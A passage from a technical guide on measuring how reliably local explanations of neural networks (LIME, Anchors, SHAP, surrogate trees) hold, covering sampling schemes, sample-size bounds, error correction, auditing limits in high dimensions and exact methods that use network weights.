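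Finding the 5 per cent figure takes only one query per application, to see whether its score is near the boundary, while fitting and testing a tree takes about a thousand. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) describes two ways to use such an easily obtained clue when estimating accuracy. A program can split the file into groups with similar values and sample from each group, or it can make each input's chance of selection proportional to the clue. In the second case, an application with five times the usual chance of selection counts a fifth as much. A poor clue makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

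Oversampling likely failures can also make the estimate of the overall share less precise. In the example, the half-and-half scheme finds about 350 unexplained predictions, while 1,000 simple random draws would find about 125. But its margin of error for the overall share is 2.5 points, compared with 2.0 for simple random draws. The margin would be smallest, at 1.9 points, if about 8 per cent of the samples came from near the boundary. More extreme oversampling makes the estimate much less precise. If only ten of the 1,000 samples came from away from the boundary, each would have a weight of 95 and could move the estimate by 9.5 points.

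Guerriero and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in their 2021 experiments with DeepEST, a program that searches for a network's wrong answers. Four times out of five, DeepEST favours inputs that look likely to fail, for instance because the network's confidence is low. Otherwise it picks at random, which gives every input a chance. They allowed 200 tests per run:

- A network for handwritten digits was wrong on 132 of 10,000 pictures. Random sampling found an average of 2.8 of these errors, and DeepEST, guided by confidence, found 65.
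- A network for photographs was wrong on 641 of 10,000. DeepEST found 85 errors and random sampling found 13, but the squared error of DeepEST's accuracy estimate was about seven times as large.

A sampling method that combined the network's confidence with each input's distance from the training data gave more precise estimates than random sampling on three of the five networks tested. Nobody has shown that confidence and distance also predict where explanations fail, so an assessor should try them on a small batch of inputs first.

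Importance sampling is most valuable when failures are very rare. With plain sampling, the number of draws needed to see even one failure is about one divided by its probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for most prompts in a test of harmful answers, importance sampling with 1,000 samples closely matched plain sampling with 10,000. Importance sampling could likewise help a lender show that fewer than one prediction in 1,000 is unexplained. When the explained proportion is near 78 per cent, plain sampling is usually good enough.

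### How many inputs to draw

With simple random draws, each input gives a 1 if its explanation passes and a 0 if it fails. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of n such results is far from the true share:

Pr[ estimate is off by ε or more ] ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

Let δ be the acceptable chance of such an error. Setting the right-hand side to at most δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

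For a margin of 3 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.03 and δ is 0.05, so n must be at least 3.689 / 0.0018, which is 2,050 inputs when rounded up.

The number of features does not appear in the formula, because each input contributes only a pass or a fail. A loan network with three features and an image network with 50,176 pixels both need 2,050 inputs. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* about a related measure, the share of cases in which a prediction stays the same when the program reveals a few more features than the explanation highlights. More features can still make explanations harder to fit and test, and an auditor who cannot choose the queries may need far more data.

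Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true share and any number of draws, so its margin is conservative. The usual formula relies on an approximation that works well for large samples, and it needs fewer inputs when the share is far from 50 per cent. For the 1,000 applications in the five-step example, it gives a margin of 2.6 points, compared with 4.3 from Hoeffding's inequality.

| Margin of error | Inputs, Hoeffding | Inputs, usual formula at 78% | Queries for the Hoeffding number, at 1,000 each |
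|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 738 | 264 | 0.74 million |
| 3 points | 2,050 | 733 | 2.05 million |
| 2 points | 4,612 | 1,649 | 4.6 million |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 6,593 | 18.4 million |

An assessor who only wants to confirm that nearly all inputs pass can sample fewer of them. If 299 randomly chosen inputs all pass, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of all inputs would pass.

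These figures are valid only if the draws are independent and the sample size was chosen in advance. An assessor who keeps drawing until the share reaches 80 per cent will tend to report too high a figure. Repeat applicants are also a problem, because 2,000 applications from 500 people who each applied four times with almost the same details contain little more information than 500 applications would.

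### Paying for the inner samples

Artificial neighbours need new queries for every applicant, so at 1,000 queries per input, a margin of 3 points requires about 2.05 million queries. Real neighbours can require far fewer. A bank with 50,000 applications on file can run the network once on each, store the results and use them for every tree. A region that holds 1 per cent of applicants would contain about 500 of them, enough to fit a tree on 250 and test it on the other 250.

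Testing each tree on fewer neighbours would also save queries, but it makes the pass-or-fail test less reliable. Suppose the assessor uses the looser cut-off, fewer than 5 per cent disagreements, and reduces the test cases from 500 to 100. A tree with a true loss of 6 per cent then has about a 28 per cent chance of passing, up from about 15 per cent, and a tree with a true loss of 3 per cent has about an 18 per cent chance of failing, up from about 1 per cent. Drawing more applicants narrows the margin of error around the estimated share but doesn't remove the bias these mistakes introduce.

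### Correcting for mistakes in the inner test

Suppose that 20 per cent of predictions are truly explained, meaning that their trees have a local loss below the threshold. The inner test passes 95 per cent of these, but also 10 per cent of the others. The recorded share is then

0.95 × 20% + 0.10 × 80% = 27%

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, study the same problem for language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect. They use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let s be the pass rate among truly explained predictions and f the pass rate among the others. Then

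true share = (recorded share − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this gives (0.27 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.20, the correct share.

With these two pass rates, the recorded share is too high when the true share is below two thirds and too low when it is above. For example, a recorded share of 78 per cent would correspond to a true share of 80 per cent.

The correction requires s to be larger than f, meaning that the test passes explained predictions more often than unexplained ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the two rates are close. With s at 60 per cent and f at 50 per cent, an error of 1 point in the recorded share changes the corrected share by 10 points.

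The assessor also has to estimate s and f. They could pick 200 of the 2,050 applicants at random and retest each applicant's tree on 10,000 new neighbours, which estimates the local loss to within about half a point. Comparing the results with those of the original test shows how often the original test was wrong. Retesting takes another two million queries if the neighbours are artificial.

Errors in s and f add to the margin of error. Suppose 160 of the 200 trees are below the threshold and 40 above it, with the pass rates from the example. For a recorded share of 78 per cent from 2,050 applicants, the usual margin is 1.8 points, but the corrected share of 80 per cent has a margin of about 4.4 points. Retesting more trees would reduce this margin more than doubling the number of applicants, which would only bring it down to 4.1 points.

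The wider interval is more reliable. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepted 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of incorrect ones, with 10,000 repetitions for each of 21 true shares. Intervals from their corrected method contained the true share about 95 per cent of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected share almost never did, except at a few values.

Lee and colleagues note that the correction still works if the retested group has a different share of correct answers, as long as s and f are the same as in the main sample. For local explanations, they may well differ. A tree with a true loss of 6 per cent often passes by luck, while one with 10 per cent almost never does, so f is larger in a population where most failing trees are just above the threshold. The safest choice is to retest a random selection of the same applicants, as in the example. The correction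 covers only mistakes in testing the trees, not cases where the fitting program missed a better tree.

### What happens when the population changes

Even a precise estimate applies only to the population the inputs were sampled from. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) proves that changing the population can reveal errors that were hidden in an explanation's average performance.

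The theorem compares a model with the simpler model that an explanation implies. On the original population, their average losses differ by at most a small amount ε₀. But there is a region where the explanation's average loss is higher by at least δ. Now replace a fraction λ of the population with inputs from that region. On the new population,

explanation's loss − model's loss ≥ λδ − ε₀

This holds because the unchanged part of the population contributes at least −(1 − λ)ε₀ to the difference, which is no lower than −ε₀, and the new part contributes at least λδ.

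For example, suppose the loss is the error rate. The model's and the explanation's error rates differ by at most 1 percentage point overall, but the explanation's is 50 points higher among applicants near the decision boundary. If such applicants replace a fifth of the population, the explanation's error rate will be at least 0.2 × 50 − 1 = 9 points higher than the model's.

Li summarises the theorem as showing that the shift leaves the original model unchanged, but the proof only limits the change in the model's own loss to λ times the largest possible loss. In the example, the model's error rate could change by up to 20 points, which is more than the 9-point gap. The theorem shows that good average performance on one population doesn't guarantee good performance on another, but it doesn't establish how likely a shift towards the region is.

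The explained proportion can change in the same way. In the example with 87.5 per cent overall and 40 per cent near the boundary, replacing a fifth of applicants with people near the boundary gives

0.8 × 87.5% + 0.2 × 40% = 78%

The network and the trees are the same as before. This calculation is approximate because the new applicants also become neighbours of other applicants and so affect their local loss. An advertising campaign aimed at people with middling credit scores could cause a shift like this, and the bank should then repeat the measurement.

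### What to state with the result

A bank or vendor that publishes an explained proportion should give enough detail for others to interpret and check it. For the loan network, with invented figures, this would include:

- The settings recorded before the measurement, with confirmation that the vendor used none of the sampled applications for training.
- The sampling method: 2,050 independent random draws, a number fixed in advance. If the program oversampled some group, the statement should give the selection probabilities and both the raw and weighted shares.
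- The recorded result: 1,599 passes, or 78 per cent, with a margin of 3 points at 95 per cent confidence by Hoeffding's inequality.
- The reliability of the inner test: pass rates of 95 per cent for explained predictions and 10 per cent for the others, estimated by retesting 200 applicants. The corrected share is 80 per cent, with a margin of 4.4 points.
- The recorded shares for important groups: 50 per cent for credit scores from 650 to 699 and 90 per cent elsewhere. A lender with different customers can use these to work out a rough figure of its own.
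- The number of queries: about 4.05 million, including those for retesting, and whether the neighbours were real or artificial.

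## What goes wrong when inputs have many dimensions

The number of outer samples, 2,050 for a margin of error of 3 points, stays the same however many features the network has. Many features make the inner test harder, because an accurate explanation may hold only in a region so small that almost no other real input falls inside it. The formula for the margin of error still works, but the assessor can't get the 2,050 pass-or-fail results it requires.

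### Auditing from records alone

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg calculated how much data an auditor needs for the inner test. The auditor has a random sample of inputs, with the network's answer and the explanation for each, and cannot query the network on anything else. This auditor could be a regulator, or a group of job applicants who pool what a company told them.

The auditor has to estimate the share of inputs whose local loss is at or above the error threshold γ. Two tolerances define success. With γ and ε₁ both at 0.1, the auditor may count an explanation with a local loss between 9 and 11 per cent either way. The estimated share may then be off by a further ε₂. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a simple method:

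1. Split the sample into a small group of inputs to audit and a large group of test cases.
2. For each audited input, find the test cases that fall in its region.
3. If there are enough of them, calculate how often surrogate and network disagree.
4. Report the share of tested inputs whose disagreement rate is above γ.

Leaving out logarithmic factors, they prove that this works with a sample of the order of

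1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

The term 1/ε₂² comes from the number of audited inputs and does not depend on the number of features. The other term contains the locality λ, the smallest local mass among the regions. With γ = ε₁ = 0.1, the auditor must measure each local loss to within 0.01, which takes roughly 1/0.01² = 10,000 test cases per region. If λ is one in a million, only one record in a million lands in the smallest region, so the auditor needs about 10 billion records. For a tolerance of 3 percentage points on the share and 95 per cent confidence, the figure is about 1.3 trillion once the constants and logarithms from the proof are included.

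A less strict auditor might accept 500 test cases per region, as in the loan example, but if each region holds one input in a million, finding 500 cases in a region still takes 500 million records.

Step 3 can mislead an auditor who has too little data, because the method leaves out every input with too few neighbours. Suppose 1,900 of 2,050 pictures have fewer than 500 real neighbours each. A result of 78 per cent then describes only the other 150 pictures, which come from the most crowded parts of the input space. The auditor should report the 1,900 as untested.

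### Why pooling weak evidence doesn't help

An auditor with only a few records per region may not be able to make up for this by combining records across thousands of regions. For example, suppose the input space is divided into a million boxes, each equally likely to contain a fresh input, and the explanation in every box is "approve everyone here". The error threshold is 9 per cent. In one network, the local loss of each box is 1, 7, 13 or 19 per cent, chosen at random. In another, it is 0.5, 10, 10 or 19.5 per cent (rounded). The explained proportion is 50 per cent for the first network and 25 per cent for the second.

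The two lists have the same average, average square and average cube, so any pattern of answers from one, two or three records in a box is equally probable under both networks. The auditor learns nothing about which network it is until four records fall in the same box, which takes about 70,000 records. Even then, a single such box would be very weak evidence.

The proof of the lower bound uses longer lists. When both tolerances are 0.01, each list has 24 rates, and the auditor learns nothing until some box holds 24 records. With a million equal boxes, that takes about 7 million records. In general, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method and nearly any data distribution, there is a network and an explainer with locality λ for which the method fails at least a third of the time if the number of records is at most

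c₀ / ( max(ε₁, ε₂) × λ^(1 − c₁ max(ε₁, ε₂)) )

where c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. For small tolerances the exponent is close to 1, so the data needed grow roughly as 1/λ, as in the upper bound.

The two bounds are far apart in absolute terms. For λ at one in a million, γ at 0.1 and both tolerances at 0.01, the upper bound is on the order of a trillion records. With the constants in its proof, the lower bound guarantees failure only up to about 13,000 records, although the direct count above gives 7 million. The lower bound concerns the hardest networks, whose outputs vary randomly within each box. A smoother network could be easier to audit, but an outsider would need a reason to believe it was smooth.

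Judging the task by its smallest region can also overstate its difficulty. *Learning Conditional Averages* analyses a closely related problem, estimating the network's average answer in each region, which is what an auditor needs for explanations like those from Anchors. The amount of data required depends on how many inputs one can pick so that none lies in another's region. If that number is at most 50, inputs whose regions have a local mass of 0.1 per cent or less make up at most 2 × 0.001 × 50 = 10 per cent of the distribution. A few tiny regions therefore do limited harm, but many small, separate regions, which one would expect with many features, are much worse.

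### The three-spheres example

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also built an example to show how small regions can get. The inputs lie on three spheres with the same centre, one just inside the next, in a space with d features. Each sphere is equally likely. The network gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other answer on the inner and outer ones. The explainer has to use a linear surrogate on a ball around the explained input. For any input on the outer sphere, and any d of at least 5, they prove that

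local loss ≥ 1/6, or local mass ≤ 3^(1−d)

A linear surrogate fails here because its boundary is flat and the spheres are curved. If a ball holds more than 3^(1−d) of the data, at least half of its data lie on two matching caps, one on the middle sphere and one on a neighbouring sphere. Each point on the middle cap has a partner directly above or below it on the other cap, with the opposite answer. To get both right, the boundary must pass through the tiny gap between them. It can do this for at most a third of the pairs, because the caps curve away from it. The surrogate gets at least one point wrong in each remaining pair, so its error on the caps is at least half of 2/3, or 1/3. Since the caps hold at least half of the ball's data, the local loss is at least 1/6.

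| Features | Largest local mass if the loss is below 1/6 | Records needed for 500 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2% | 40,500 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 10 million |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 580 billion |
| 30 | 1 in 69 trillion | 34,000 trillion |

This limits the explained proportion as well as the audit. Suppose the assessor sets the error threshold at 5 per cent and requires a local mass of at least 1 per cent. With six or more features, no input on the outer sphere can pass. A third of all inputs lie on that sphere, so the explained proportion is at most 67 per cent for any explainer of this type.

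The example is deliberately extreme. With ten features, the gap between the middle and outer spheres is about 1/360,000 of the radius, and few real datasets look like that. For real images, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg base their argument on how explanations look. SmoothGrad, for instance, marks the importance of each pixel, and its maps follow the outlines of a picture so closely that they would hardly apply to any other. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure local mass. They consider Anchors auditable on tables with few features, which fits the earlier finding that the average anchor applied to 16.6 per cent of loans.

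### Sampling inside the region with queries

An assessor who can run the network on chosen inputs can generate 500 points inside a region and query the network on each, instead of waiting for real inputs to land there. This works however small the region's local mass is. In the spheres example with ten features, 500 queries replace 10 million records.

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) analyses how an auditor who chooses the queries can test whether a model's answer depends on a particular feature. The auditor can query random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If at least a share ε of all such pairs get different answers, about (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) pairs are enough to find one that does with probability 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 per cent and δ = 5 per cent, that is about 3,000 pairs, regardless of the number of features.

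Knowing the type of model can help far more. If the model is linear and its owner truthfully supplies the closest input with the opposite answer, one query is enough to show whether the model uses a given feature. The difference between the two inputs is parallel to the model's weights, so a feature that doesn't change has a weight of zero. Neural networks don't have this structure, so the result for random testing is more relevant to them.

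Generated points come from a distribution that the assessor chose, so results on them may not carry over to real inputs. In the spheres example, an assessor might test the surrogate "always the outer sphere's answer" in a ball of radius 0.5 around an outer point, in ten dimensions. In that ball, the network gives the other answer only in an extremely thin layer around the middle sphere, which contains about two in a million uniformly random points. The surrogate would pass almost any test on such points. But about a third of the real inputs in the ball lie on the middle sphere, so its local loss is about 33 per cent.

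*Learning Conditional Averages* proves that estimating the average answers can still be impossible for someone who knows the network's answer to every input. Those averages depend on how real inputs are spread within each region, which can only be learned from data.

Sampling can also miss small regions where an explanation fails. Suppose it fails in one corner of a box, and the corner spans half of each side. With d features, the corner fills 2^(−d) of the box, which is a quarter for two features and about one millionth for 20. By the same calculation as for Ecertify, a 95 per cent chance of at least one query landing in the corner requires about 3,000 uniform queries with 10 features, 3.1 million with 20 and 3.2 billion with 30.

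Whether the corner matters depends on how the real inputs are distributed. Suppose it contains the applicants who are above the midpoint of the box on all 20 features. If the features vary independently, about one applicant in a million is in the corner. If the features all rise and fall together, half of the applicants are in it, and a test on uniformly sampled points would almost certainly miss a failure that affects them.

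A smaller box with the same center and half the width in every feature also fills only 2^(−d) of the whole. With 20 features, a uniform sample of 10,000 points will almost certainly contain none from this inner box, so the test provides very little information about the inputs most similar to the applicant. Sampling separately from boxes of several sizes fixes this but requires more queries.

Koriche and colleagues give a more encouraging result for explanations that use few features. For inputs of d yes-or-no facts, a number of samples polynomial in k, log d and 1/ε is enough to guarantee a k-fact formula whose error is within ε of the best such formula's. Going from 20 facts to 20,000 multiplies log d by only 3.3. The guarantee assumes an exact search, which can become slow on large problems.

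The guarantee is relative to the best formula of the same length, which may itself be poor. The neighbourhood also changes with d. If each fact flips with 27 per cent probability, as in the main tests, a neighbour differs from the input in about five facts out of 20, but in about 270 out of 1,000. To keep the average at five, the assessor must lower the flipping probability to about 0.5 per cent. This doesn't affect the guarantee for the exact search. For the faster method, the sample size required by the guarantee grows as cosh⁴(σ/2), where σ measures how tightly the neighbours cluster around the input, so lowering the probability this far would increase it more than a thousandfold.

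Collecting more explanations doesn't rule out small violations either. Günther and colleagues show that their result on uninformative rules also holds for any finite number of rules that don't overlap, because changing a model's answers in tiny parts of the input space can make it satisfy every rule. They leave open what a user could conclude with high probability, and estimating an explained proportion requires only that kind of conclusion.

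### Data with few effective dimensions

Real inputs rarely fill the whole input space. For example, a tumour's radius almost exactly determines its perimeter, so data on these two features vary along nearly one dimension. *The Limits of AI Explainability* examines how much this lower dimension helps, measuring an explanation's complexity by its length in bits.

A surrogate can approximate a network by dividing the input space into a grid of small cells and giving one constant output in each. If the network has d features that run from 0 to 1, and its output changes by at most L per unit of distance, the grid needs about L√d/(2δ) cells along each side to keep the error within δ everywhere. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, that makes 64 cells for two features and 1.1 trillion for ten. The size of this explanation grows exponentially with d.

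The grid shows only that an explanation of this size is sufficient, since a particular network may have a shorter description. The paper also gives a lower bound of order L/2^(k/d) on the error of a k-bit explanation, and presents this as confirmation that exponential growth is unavoidable. But setting the bound equal to δ and solving for k gives d × log₂(L/δ), which grows only in proportion to d.

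A counting argument shows that the worst networks need very large surrogates. With ten features, dividing each feature's range into five parts gives 5^10 = 9,765,625 cells. Suppose a network's output has a small bump in each cell, either 0.1 up or 0.1 down. Two networks that differ in one bump are 0.2 apart there, so no surrogate can be less than 0.1 away from both. At that accuracy, each of the 2^9,765,625 possible networks needs its own surrogate, and some of these surrogates must take nearly 10 million bits to write down. A trained network may be much more regular than these.

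Local explanations can be far shorter. Within a distance of δ/L from the explained input, the output changes by at most δ, so a single constant is accurate enough. The paper states that an explanation for a ball of any radius r needs only about log(Lr/δ) bits. But the proof supports this bound only up to a radius of δ/L, because it divides larger balls into smaller regions and doesn't count the bits needed to store a constant for each.

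Balls of that size fill very little of the input space when there are many features. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, the radius is 0.1, and the ball fits in a box with sides of 0.2. With ten features, the box fills 0.2^10 of the space, or about one ten-millionth. The explanation is very short, but if inputs are spread evenly, it has too little local mass to be tested on real records.

Low effective dimension improves the length of explanations and the local mass. The paper measures effective dimension by counting the boxes of side ε needed to cover the data. If that number grows as ε^(−b) when the boxes shrink, the data have effective dimension b, and b replaces d in the exponent. In the paper's example, inputs with 1,000 features lie close to a 10-dimensional surface.

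This reduction is enormous, but the number of boxes can still be far too large. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, the grid for the full space has about 10^2,199 cells. Covering the surface takes about 316^10 = 10^25 boxes, because each box has side δ/(L√d) and d is still 1,000, the full number of features. With two effective dimensions, 100,000 boxes would be enough.

An assessor can roughly estimate the effective dimension from past records. If doubling the radius of a ball around an applicant multiplies the number of records inside by about eight, the data have about three dimensions at that scale, since 2³ = 8. Halving the radius then removes seven eighths of the records. In data that fill 20 dimensions evenly, it would remove all but about one in a million. The assessor should check this around many applicants, because the effective dimension may be higher in some parts of the data than in others.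 Using the effective dimension doesn't help with the spheres, because they have d − 1 dimensions.

Low effective dimension helps only if the test uses inputs from the region where the real data lie. Günther and colleagues prove this for SHAP with a simple example in which two features are always equal, so all real inputs lie on the diagonal of a square. The usual version of SHAP keeps one feature of the input being explained and replaces the other with values from elsewhere, so it evaluates the network off the diagonal. The network's outputs there can be anything without affecting its outputs on real inputs. For the class of networks in their example, SHAP's explanations therefore give no information about the network's outputs on real inputs beyond the prediction being explained.

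### Explaining in a few meaningful features

*The Limits of AI Explainability* recommends reducing the number of features before looking for an explanation. Instead of 50,176 pixels, the surrogate might use ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the picture contains a wheel. Ten such features have only 1,024 combinations, so many real pictures share each one. Those pictures can serve as neighbours, and the local mass may be large enough for an ordinary test.

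The patches that LIME uses for photographs reduce the number of features to perhaps a few dozen, which makes the formula easier to fit. But "patch 12 is visible" refers to a part of one particular photograph, so the photograph's only neighbours are altered copies of it. We can test the explanation on other pictures only if the features mean the same thing in every picture.

The program that turns an input into these features, the feature map, may also discard information that the network uses. According to *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, inadequate feature representations are one cause of poor fidelity. The loss this causes has a simple lower limit. A surrogate has to give the same answer to all inputs with the same feature values, so at best it gives the network's majority answer for each combination. If the network approves a share p of the applicants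 with a given combination, then

smallest possible local loss = average of min(p, 1 − p) over the applicants in the region

Suppose a feature map reduces a loan application to a credit-score band and a loan-size band, and a region contains three combinations of these. Half of the applicants have a combination for which the network approves 99 per cent, 30 per cent have one for which it approves 95 per cent, and 20 per cent have one for which it approves 80 per cent. The smallest possible loss is

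0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 6%

No surrogate built on these two features can meet an error threshold of 5 per cent, however large it is. An assessor can estimate the lowest error these features allow before fitting any surrogate, provided there are enough applicants with each combination of feature values. If that error is above the threshold, the assessor needs better features, because a deeper tree can't reduce it.

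In the spheres example, using an input's distance from the centre as a feature solves the problem. The network's answer depends only on that distance, so a rule with two cut-offs on it reproduces every answer, however many original features there are. This works only if someone thinks of using distance as a feature. For photographs, useful features usually come from another trained model, such as a wheel detector, which makes its own mistakes.

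These mistakes may not show up in the local loss. If the detector misses 8 per cent of wheels, and the network fails to recognise cars in the same pictures, the surrogate "wheel detected, so car" may match the network almost perfectly. But its explanation for those pictures, that they contain no wheel, is false. The assessor therefore has to test the detector separately, on pictures that people have labelled, and report its error rate next to the explained proportion.

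## Checking the estimate with access to the network's weights

Testing an explanation on random points in a region can miss a small corner where it fails. Someone who has the network's weights can sometimes calculate the share of inputs for which the explanation fails, or prove for which inputs it holds. Depending on the method, this has worked for networks with a few dozen to a few tens of thousands of neurons. Many networks used for loan decisions are small enough for this, but large language models are far too big.

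### Counting the inputs on which a rule fails

Anchors estimates the precision of its rules from a sample of matching inputs. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues checked these estimates by counting the matching inputs instead. They wrote the network, the rule and the set of valid inputs as one Boolean formula, a statement built from true-or-false variables. Model counting means counting the variable settings that make such a formula true. They divided one such count by another to get the precision.

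If an application consists of five yes-or-no facts and a rule for approval fixes two of them, eight inputs match the rule. If the network approves seven of them, the rule's precision is 87.5 per cent.

Ordinary networks are hard to write as logical formulas because their neurons multiply and add decimals. Narodytska and colleagues used binarized networks, in which every weight and every signal between layers is either 1 or −1. Each neuron's output then depends only on whether enough of its inputs match its weights, which is easy to express in logic. The networks had three blocks of layers with about 25 neurons per layer, and their formulas had between 80,000 and 290,000 clauses. Exact counting wasn't feasible even at this size, so the researchers used ApproxMC3. This program divides the solutions at random into groups of roughly equal size, counts the solutions in one group and multiplies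 by the number of groups.

They explained 300 predictions on each of three datasets that Ribeiro and colleagues had used. Anchors reported an average precision of about 99 per cent on all three, but the counts disagreed:

| Data | Average gap, all inputs matching the rule | Average gap, matching inputs near the explained one |
|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 13 points | 8 points |
| Census records | 34 points | 20 points |
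| Released prisoners | 25 points | 21 points |

An input is "near" the explained one if it differs from it in at most half of the features outside the rule. ApproxMC3 guarantees only that a count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth, four times out of five, but the errors observed in earlier studies were about 4 per cent, which is too small to account for gaps like these.

The gaps between Anchors' estimates and the counts are probably better evidence that precision depends on the distribution of inputs than that Anchors samples badly. Narodytska and colleagues conclude that the estimates are sometimes unrealistically high, but their count gives every valid input the same weight. For the middle column, they also treated every combination of feature values as valid, even impossible ones such as a husband who has never married. Anchors takes the features outside the rule from real records,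 so it estimates precision over a different distribution. Sampling error could hardly make the estimates average 99 per cent if the precision were 65 per cent.

They also point out that plain sampling can estimate the same precision very efficiently when every combination is valid. Counting is more useful when complicated constraints define the region, because very few random inputs may meet them. Finding test points by trial and error then takes too many draws, while a counting program works from the constraints directly.

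### Why exact counts are out of reach

Thirty yes-or-no features have about a billion combinations, which a computer can try in 18 minutes at a million queries per second. At the same rate, trying every combination of sixty features would take about 36,500 years. A faster method would have to use the weights, and there is a strong reason to think no method is fast for every network.

This is because networks can carry out logical operations. For features equal to 0 or 1, a neuron that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 1 only if a and b are both 1, and 1 − a changes a 1 to a 0 and a 0 to a 1. With enough such neurons, a network can check proposed solutions to a puzzle, such as whether a school timetable has any clashes. Counting the inputs that pass the check then means counting the puzzle's solutions. Computer scientists call the class of such counting problems #P ("sharp P"). A problem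 is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found a fast method for any #P-hard problem, and few expect to.

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes an exact method for continuous features. A verification program checks whether a box contains both inputs that have a certain property and inputs that lack it. If it does, the program halves the box and checks each half. The method took almost four hours on a network with only two features and two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

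#P-hardness concerns the worst cases, so a particular network may be easy. It also doesn't rule out sampling, which promises only a small absolute error. A sample of 2,050 inputs can't distinguish a share of one in a billion from zero, but an assessor with an error threshold of 5 per cent has no need to.

### The linear formulas inside a ReLU network

Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. Such a neuron is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to z. Here is an invented loan network with two of them, where c is the credit score:

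output = 0.5 + 0.02 × max(0, c − 660) − 0.02 × max(0, c − 680)

Up to a score of 660, both neurons are off and the output is 0.5. From 660 to 680, only one is on, and the output is 0.5 + 0.02 × (c − 660). Above 680, both are on, their slopes cancel, and the output stays at 0.9. The network is exactly linear in each of these regions. If the bank approves applicants whose output is above 0.8, it approves those with scores above 675.

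The same holds for larger ReLU networks. Once we know which neurons are on, every remaining step is a weighted sum, and combining weighted sums gives another weighted sum. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, write this with matrices. For two hidden layers, leaving out constant terms, it is

f(x) = W₃ A₂ W₂ A₁ W₁ x

The W matrices contain the weights. A₁ and A₂ have a 1 on the diagonal for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. All inputs with the same on-off pattern share one formula. If the network converts its final score into a probability, the formula gives the score before that conversion.

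An assessor with the weights can therefore get an exact linear explanation of any prediction from a single run of the network, without fitting anything. Its local loss is zero throughout its region, but that region may be tiny. A network with h neurons has up to 2^h patterns, and with several hundred neurons, perhaps hardly any two applicants share a pattern. The explanation would then fail any reasonable requirement for local mass. The assessor can check this by running the network on all the applicants on file and counting how many have each pattern.

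### Turning the whole network into a tree

RENTT, a program by Monke and colleagues, arranges the formulas in a decision tree that gives the same outputs as the network. Each question in the tree is whether a particular neuron is on. The previous answers determine which neurons in earlier layers are on, so the question reduces to whether a weighted sum of the original features is above zero. For a network with hidden layers of two and three neurons, the tree has five questions on each path and up to 32 leaves, each with its own formula.

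A complete tree for 100 neurons could have about 10^30 leaves. RENTT builds only the branches that the training examples reach. On three small tabular datasets, its running time grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.3 to 1.5. For ECDT, an earlier program, the power was about 19. Monke and colleagues extrapolated both to 10,000 neurons:

| | RENTT | ECDT |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 to 30 minutes | about 6 × 10^49 years |
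| Memory | 31 to 630 gigabytes | at least 2 × 10^23 gigabytes |

Much of the saving comes from leaving out branches for patterns that did not occur in training. The Iris dataset, for example, describes 150 flowers, so its tree can have at most 150 leaves however many neurons the network has. The tree matches the network exactly on every pattern that did occur, but an input with a new pattern needs a new branch. Monke and colleagues warn that the method may still scale badly for images.

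The tree has perfect fidelity, but it may be too complicated to understand. With 15 features and 100 neurons, the path to a single prediction contains 100 questions with up to 15 weights each, or up to 1,500 numbers, which would exceed any sensible complexity limit. Monke and colleagues therefore used the tree to calculate how much each feature contributes to the output, and found that LIME and SHAP often gave different answers. They acknowledge that some of these differences may reflect different meanings of "importance".

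Short explanations can be hard to find even for a small decision tree. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, consider sets of features that, once fixed, keep a prediction the same with at least a chosen probability. Finding such a set with no superfluous features is NP-hard for decision trees, so no known method is fast in every case. One difficulty is that fixing another feature can lower the probability. Suppose a model refuses only people who have debts and no job, and all four combinations of debts and job are equally common. For an approved applicant with debts and a job, the probability of approval is 75 per cent with nothing fixed, 50 per cent with the debts fixed, and 100 per cent with both fixed.

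Bassan and colleagues prove that the average over all applicants, however, never falls when one fixes another feature. This average is the probability that two random applicants who share the fixed features get the same answer. It is 62.5 per cent with nothing fixed, 75 per cent with debts fixed, and 100 per cent with both features fixed. They use this result to find a set with no superfluous features for the whole model in polynomial time, even for a neural network, provided that a fixed dataset stands in for the true distribution. But this gives one list of features for everybody, judged by its average, so it doesn't show how many applicants have a good explanation of their own.

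### Proving what the network does on part of a region

For some purposes, an assessor needs only a large set of inputs on which the network's answer is certain. Mathematicians call the set of all inputs that lead to a given output its preimage. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska (2025) improved PREMAP, a program that finds part of the preimage and proves that every input in that part has the required output.

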